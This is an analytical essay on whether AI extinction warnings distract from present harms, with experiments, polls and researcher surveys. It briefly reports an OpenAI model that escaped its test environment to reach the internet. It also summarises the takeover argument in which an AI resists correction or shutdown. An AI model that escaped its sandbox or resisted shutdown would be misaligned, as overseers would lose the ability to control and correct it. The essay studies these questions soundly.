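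This evidence is better than assertion, but it can't settle the matter. In 2023 ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything to do with AI, and searches about bias might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings. Foundations also tend to plan grants well in advance, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up yet. Hoes and Gilardi avoided the problem with the search data by running experiments in which they controlled what people read.

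Competition for limited space in the news, which Hilgartner and Bosk's model predicts, could also cause distraction without any of the four effects. This seems to be what worries Mollick. Swoboda and colleagues reply that one topic can gain attention without another losing it. That is true, but sometimes another topic does lose attention. They judge the claims of distraction to be "largely unsupported", and they are right on the evidence they examined, though they have not shown that distraction doesn't happen.

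### Do the warnings enrich the companies?

The claim that AI companies profit from the warnings often appears alongside the distraction argument, but it could be true even if the warnings distracted nobody. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes apocalyptic announcements as "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes both complaints, arguing that the choice between apocalypse and redemption hides data centres and AI weapons from view while technology executives get extremely rich.

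Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is a more surprising critic because he also thinks AI is dangerous. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted that he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. In October 2026, he predicted that AI would lead to deaths and called for more regulation, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

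Yet a month earlier, Marcus (2026) had argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful". Marcus wrote that venture capitalists invest billions more each time somebody screams that AI will kill everyone. He argued that the resulting concentration of power is itself a danger, and that none of the safety research the doomers have sponsored has solved the central problem.

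Warnings and investment have both increased as AI has become more capable, so they would rise together even if neither caused the other. To show that warnings bring in money, a study would have to compare investment after major warnings with investment at other times, and account for new products released in the same weeks. Fear is also a risky marketing strategy because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, a frightened public may demand immediate regulation.

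The warnings could also strengthen the companies by persuading people to join or found them. Fear of badly built AI may convince talented people that they should build it first, which is roughly what Coxon said of Anthropic. The companies would then gain staff and a sense of mission, whatever investors believe. This version of Marcus's claim is more plausible than the one about venture capitalists, though it too needs evidence about why people took the jobs.

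### Whether sincerity answers the charge

Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, senior people at the companies tone down their fears when they talk to the press. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed this up in a post that Marcus reproduces: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) for superintelligence, which a company would have little reason to advertise. Wright reported that Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, left the company and gave a similar warning.

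The views of a few outspoken researchers don't show what most of their colleagues think. But Marcus and Ball, who both consider the warnings harmful, accept that the people giving them mean what they say. There is little reason to believe that the warnings are entirely a cynical sales campaign.

Critics have also asked why people who believe AI could cause extinction keep building it. In 2023 Marcus asked why they were "working on this at all", according to CGTN. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* similarly argued that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. One possible answer is that rivals would carry on regardless, so a careful company does more good by continuing than by stopping. Somebody could sincerely believe that, though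 it is also a very convenient belief for anyone with a well-paid job at an AI company.

Even if the warnings are sincere, that rebuts only the charge of dishonesty. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London whom Ball cites, has pointed out that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers, intentionally or not. An honest warning can still impress investors and displace other news. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has promoted a myth of geniuses whose inventions are beyond most people's comprehension, and now seems to believe it, which would make its staff sincere but wrong.

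### Do insiders exaggerate?

According to the introduction to Ball's September article, most of the insiders' predictions have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable. Ball also complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at 10%, a number that "seems plucked out of thin air".

Some prominent predictions about AI have been embarrassingly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk had wrongly expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five predictions are far too few to give a success rate, and the site chooses the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than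 average.

Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
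| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

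Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated AI progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

Ball and Todd therefore agree that the leaders missed deadlines, but differ over how much that matters. If an executive promises something by December and it arrives the following August, the forecast was wrong, but it was still much more useful to a government trying to prepare than one that was off by almost 30 years.

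Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But the list includes Todd's own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. The comparison is also limited mostly to test scores and revenue. Like most forecasters, Todd did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

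Even some forecasts that sounded extreme have held up fairly well. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a single year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75%.

Prominent sceptics have made bad predictions of their own, so critics can no longer assume that people who expect rapid progress are exaggerating. In November 2024 the commentator Ed Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", as Luu notes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics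 that AI has since made, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

### Why fast progress does not establish extinction risk

Rapid progress is only one part of the case that AI could cause human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument, which begins with people failing to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. The AI then has reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. When people notice a problem and try to correct the AI or switch it off, it resists, and it wins because it is so much more capable. Todd's figures support expecting very capable AI, but they are little evidence of what such an AI would want or whether people could stop it.

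Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of superhuman AI within a decade is 50%, the chance that it would escape human control is 20%, and the chance that an escaped AI would kill everyone is 10%. Then

chance of extinction = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

If faster progress makes superhuman AI certain to arrive, the answer rises only to 2%. Faster progress could also leave less time for safety research, and if that doubled the chance of escape to 40%, the answer would be 4%. Progress on mathematics tests is a good reason to raise one's estimate, but how far depends on two numbers the tests don't measure.

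Marcus mainly attacks the last step in the argument for extinction. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human, and Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. Marcus thinks the best attempt is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but finds that attempt unconvincing. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says AI will kill everyone by 2030. It is less of a problem for existential risk in Bostrom's broader sense, which includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

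Others think people would have plenty of chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) argues that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until somebody had automated the whole economy, so it would have a reason to keep them alive, and they would have many opportunities to change course. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later opportunities would help much, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. They may be overestimating what intelligence alone can achieve, but anyone relying on people to switch the system off is assuming that they will notice the danger in time and agree to act.

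### The argument from human frailty

Some critics accept that AI could cause a disaster but expect human failings to be responsible. People are careless, greedy and prone to believe hype, and their institutions often regulate badly. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
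2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The breach at OpenAI illustrates this argument. According to Melanie Mitchell, ordinary security would have prevented it, and people didn't need a theory of superintelligence to know that a sealed test environment shouldn't have an internet connection. The Noema essay likewise argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on "tangible and pressing challenges", without making extinction a global priority.

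The fourth step is the weak one, because a precaution can be worth taking anyway and still not be sufficient. People can also work on ordinary safeguards and takeover scenarios at the same time, and they may need the scenarios to choose the safeguards. An engineer who has never imagined a model looking for a way out of its test environment has less reason to check for a forgotten connection.

The first step is also less secure than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each work carefully on their own, but whose results become dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender could say that combining them without enough thought is a human failing. But by that standard almost every accident with any technology comes from human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty becomes too broad to act on.

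Ordinary safeguards also improve through failure. Engineers have learned a lot from collapsed bridges, and OpenAI can close the route its model used to reach the internet. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligence is possible, humanity will probably get only one chance to respond correctly, and the argument from human frailty gives no reason to think otherwise.

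## Experiments on whether warnings crowd out other worries

Researchers could not separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT using search data from 2023. In an experiment, they choose at random who reads the warnings and then ask everyone about present harms, so any difference between the groups must come from the warnings or from chance.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record in advance so they could not quietly change them to fit the results.

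### The headline experiments

The first study took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology and didn't let anyone take part twice.

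Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about dangers AI poses now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

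Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people might answer this "capability" question partly by thinking about how bad the outcome would be. In Study 2 the researchers therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both on scales from 1 to 10. They used all three questions in Study 3.

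Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. Reading about extinction did not reverse that order. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since the end of humanity would have a much larger impact than a biased hiring program. Perhaps many participants rated anything bad as high-impact.

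Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about present harms, which goes a little beyond these ratings, because worry doesn't depend only on likelihood. A homeowner may think a burglary far more likely than a fire and still worry more about the fire.

The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69, so a few would probably look significant by chance without the correction. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

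| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
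| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for present harms is a fall. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This could be a contrast effect, because a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But Study 3 found a slight rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, a range that includes a small distraction effect but not a large one.

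### Substitutes or complements

In Study 1, headlines about extinction raised AI's perceived capability to cause present harms by nearly two-thirds as much as its perceived capability to cause existential ones. The two worries rose together, whereas the crowding-out complaint assumes that more of one means less of the other. People who read that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of AI in general.

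The effect on worry about present harms was smaller in Study 3 and could have been due to chance. The experiments are therefore better evidence that warnings don't crowd out other worries than that they increase them. This fits the pandemic studies, in which people paid much less attention to climate change but worried about it almost as much as before.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...".

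The word "automatically" matters because participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. Months of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, as a newspaper editor does when deciding which story leads the front page. They could rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten.

Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, so their results can't rule out competition for newspaper space, parliamentary time or grants. If an editor drops an investigation into a hiring program to make room for an interview about extinction, readers may never learn about the program, and so never worry about it. To test for this kind of crowding out, researchers could give editors or grant-makers a fixed number of places to fill and see what they drop when an extinction story or proposal arrives.

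### Longer warnings

Another possible explanation for the lack of distraction is that five headlines are too weak to distract anyone. They shifted people's views by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even on the danger they described. Longer articles, videos and talks seem to have larger effects, though most studies of them are less rigorous.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risk, tested ten news items and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people in December 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and about 40% added AI to the list or moved it up.

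In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and this time also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. An item from *The Economist* raised AI's place on the list for 52% of the participants who read it, and items from CNN, CNBC and *TIME* did so for 48%. Two Fox News items did so for around 30%, and participants also trusted Fox less.

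Neither test had a control group. Participants answered the same question twice within minutes, with an alarming article in between, so they could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Only 50 people saw each item, so the gap between *The Economist* and CNN comes to two people. The researchers also didn't check whether the effects lasted.

The Observatory's tests also provide little evidence about crowding out, because they didn't include questions about present harms. The list of three events isn't good evidence either, because people with a full list can add AI only by removing something else. Someone who replaces asteroids with AI may be just as worried about asteroids as before.

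Johanna, an Oxford master's student, did use a control group in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three other groups read an article about catastrophic risks from AI that was fearful, hopeful or a mixture of the two. The fearful version raised people's sense of the danger most: 9% of its readers rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. All three versions increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful version, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. There was only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the experiment tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

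Two studies from 2026 found that warnings still change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans articles about AI and asked for their views before and after. The 97 who read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and major harms to society changed their views substantially. Because the packet covered both kinds of danger, the study can't show whether worry about one displaced worry about the other.

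That experiment was mainly meant to compare neutral articles that described AI in human terms with versions that avoided such language. Ball had objected that human terms make AI companies look less responsible. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various accidents, and found that human-sounding language had little or no immediate effect, though reading it for years might still have an effect.

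Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave the talk, so he was measuring the effect of his own speech. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median moved by a single step. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

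Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group, so the exact figures mean little for the general public.

### Which messages people would act on

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, by signing a petition or contacting a politician, rather than only worry. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 and used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

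Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. This method avoids people's tendency to call everything important when they give ratings.

Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children all did well, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the exact wording. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The paper's summary nevertheless says that it did worst "across all demographics".

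Trippenbach and colleagues, who came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, take the risk of extinction seriously. They say early warnings moved them to action, and they want laws that reduce catastrophic risk. They didn't set out to belittle the danger, but they aren't disinterested, because they use the result to argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms.

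The scores only rank the themes against each other, so they don't show how many of the 18 messages, if any, made people want to act. The survey also measured what people found compelling and didn't test whether they would act on it.

Worry about jobs may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. In an experiment with 2,440 US adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), this barely affected support for retraining or a universal basic income. So messages about jobs may do better than messages about extinction when the two are compared, but still lead few people to write to a politician.

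These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants could worry about everything at once, while Trippenbach's had to choose. Worries about AI can rise together, but people are more willing to act on some than on others. Some worries could therefore crowd out others among campaigners even if they don't in readers' minds. On this evidence, extinction would be a poor choice of main issue for an organisation that can run only one petition.

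### Saturation, disbelief or a poor message

There is only weak evidence that extinction messages might do badly because people have heard them too often. If that were the reason, critics would be right that more talk adds little. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks how many Americans name AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. These are rough figures from small samples on Prolific, but such a rise would be unlikely if the public had stopped listening. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that few people had ever searched Google for "AI extinction", so few can have grown tired of looking it up.

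The Harvard survey suggests that warnings have less effect on people who already know the arguments. Of those who had heard "a great deal" about the subject, 22% raised their estimate, compared with 60% of those who had heard a little. More warnings about extinction may therefore have little effect on people who go to lectures about it, but still affect the general public.

Disbelief explains more of people's resistance to warnings about catastrophic risk than competition with other worries does. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on messages that the research firm Engagious tested on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second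 round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

Engagious gives no figures for the change, and the second script also differed in other ways, such as by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Still, the result makes sense, because a real event gives people evidence that an executive's opinion doesn't, especially if they suspect the executive of selling something. Menon and Zhang's study may show similar disbelief about jobs. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased people's worry, perhaps because nearer dates seemed less credible.

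But belief isn't enough to make people act. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27% of US voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Some people also reject the warnings without calling them false. Rethink Priorities reports in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that the most common reason people gave for disagreeing with the 2023 extinction statement was that other problems, such as climate change, were more important.

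Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and take little interest in dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The wording of the messages may also be part of the explanation. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly worded message could have pulled down the average for existential risk, as happened with mental health.

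In Johanna's experiment, support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work, which points to a more specific fault in the messages. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone, but not what anyone could do about it, has little reason to sign a petition. Disbelief and poor messages are hard to separate, since a better message may be one that people find easier to believe. Both explanations fit the evidence better than saturation does.

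Campaigners may not always have to choose between themes. Engagious found that people supported the six policies it tested, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots harming children will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which could also catch more dangerous failures. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to keep an AI system under human control.

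## What the public and AI researchers say in surveys

Most Americans say they are worried when pollsters ask whether AI could threaten human survival, but hardly any mention AI when asked what politicians should talk about. The results of surveys of AI researchers depend on the question in much the same way, so people who think extinction gets too much attention and people who think it gets too little can each cite a large, recent survey.

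### Questions that mention the danger

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) about AI threatening human survival. Roser (2026) quotes the question in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

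The words "could potentially" set a low bar. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if that includes a small risk.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. This suggests that an AI takeover isn't most people's main fear, but it doesn't show that the 52% were thinking of present harms, since a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic would also fit their answer.

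A poll for *Politico* came closer to measuring how likely people think the worst outcome is. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. Asked whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Some of the 17% were probably expressing alarm rather than estimating a probability, since even people who work on preventing an AI disaster rarely put the chance that high.

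CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a much milder outcome than extinction. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In other polls that month that also covered the pace of AI development, support for slowing down or pausing depended on the answer choices. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from an online poll of 1,277 adults, reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026).

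| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, 13–15 September | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Slowing down would be good, or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Four options, including stopping until someone can evaluate safety | 30% stop until then, 47% slow down |

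Offering a middle answer can also affect survey results. Roser notes that 37% of people chose the middle answer when the Pew Research Center asked whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked people to choose between more harm and more good from AI in their daily lives, and 34% chose good.

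These polls followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. Yet Americans had mostly formed a poor opinion of AI before September, and it barely changed. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which is within the margin of error. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March.

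Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise among liberals is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has heard the warnings and stopped listening. Among conservatives, three years of warnings seem to have had no overall effect.

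The political gap also depends on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Many Republicans apparently see some danger but don't think it is severe.

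Fairly few people accept the charge that warnings are a sales technique. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Goodwill toward AI companies doesn't explain this, since 74% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in their leaders.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, so almost anyone with a phone could be sampled. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its panel. Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be very inaccurate. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% using a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's trend is probably better evidence than its exact percentages, because most errors of this kind would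 affect both years.

Worry is growing in Britain as well, as the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates. In an older survey, from 2023, the Office for National Statistics gave British people a list of ways AI could make their lives worse. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common choices were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, with worse customer service fourth.

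### Issues people raise themselves

Pollsters distinguish between how worried people are about an issue and its salience, which is how readily they name it unprompted or base their vote on it. Most people would probably say they were concerned about unsafe bridges if asked, but few would think of bridges when choosing a member of Congress.

Few US voters name AI as the one issue they most want their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) put that question to 2,779 registered voters in July, and they answered in their own words. Economic issues came first with 29%, including 15% for the cost of living. Government ethics and reform got 9%, immigration 7%, healthcare 5%, and foreign policy and Trump 4% each. Pew listed every topic that reached 4%, and AI wasn't among them. The true share for AI could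 be a little higher than Pew's count, because Pew may have counted voters who wanted to hear about AI taking jobs under the economy.

Pew conducted its survey before the warnings in September, but AI doesn't seem to have become a leading issue afterwards. On 29 October, five days before the election, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's results.

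Congressional staff didn't expect AI to decide many votes either. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff to predict which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Of those surveyed, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named "artificial intelligence/data centers". That category included data centres, which some people oppose because of noise, so the share thinking of extinction was probably even smaller.

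The poll Jain reported fits the same pattern, since far more voters thought extinction likely than put AI among their top issues. The rising share of Americans who name AI among the most likely causes of human extinction doesn't contradict this. The Existential Risk Observatory's question mentions extinction but not AI, and people seldom think about extinction when they consider an election.

Even voters who care about AI have little reason to choose one party over the other. Pew asked people which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. In every other area, at most 33% chose neither. Perhaps the parties had no clear positions on AI, or people didn't know what the positions were.

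These survey results give some support to critics of extinction talk. If 73% of adults are already concerned, another general warning would alarm fairly few new people. A candidate who campaigned mainly on extinction would also be ignoring what most voters asked to hear about.

People who think the risk is neglected can reply that laws can stay weak despite wide public concern, because worry has little effect on politicians unless it also affects votes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. A senator who votes against such standards defies that majority but may lose very few votes over it, while the companies have a strong reason to lobby the senator.

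The polls are less useful for settling whether concern about extinction has crowded out attention to AI's present harms. It hasn't displaced voters' concern about the cost of living, but Pew's list also omits deepfakes and biased hiring programs, so it can't show whether one worry about AI has displaced another. A low ranking also doesn't prove that extinction gets too little attention, because voters were naming a campaign topic and weren't asked to consider how likely extinction is or how many people would die.

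### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Several of the team work at AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that ran similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

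The survey asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

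Each researcher also answered one of three more direct questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

Those two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Round numbers may partly explain the inconsistency. On the general question, 47% of researchers answered about 10% or higher, and on the question about control, 51% did. When many people answer either 5% or 10%, that four-point difference, which could be due to chance, is enough to double the median.

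Wording affected predictions about when AI would overtake people even more. Researchers thought machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects make any single answer unreliable.

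The researchers also predicted AI's progress in mathematics poorly. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. AI has since solved many open problems, so expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think it is a mistake to treat AI researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for probabilities conceals how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024, they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into categories, assigning each answer to at most three.

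Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, which O’Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the media and in policy. But no other worry was common either:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
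| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

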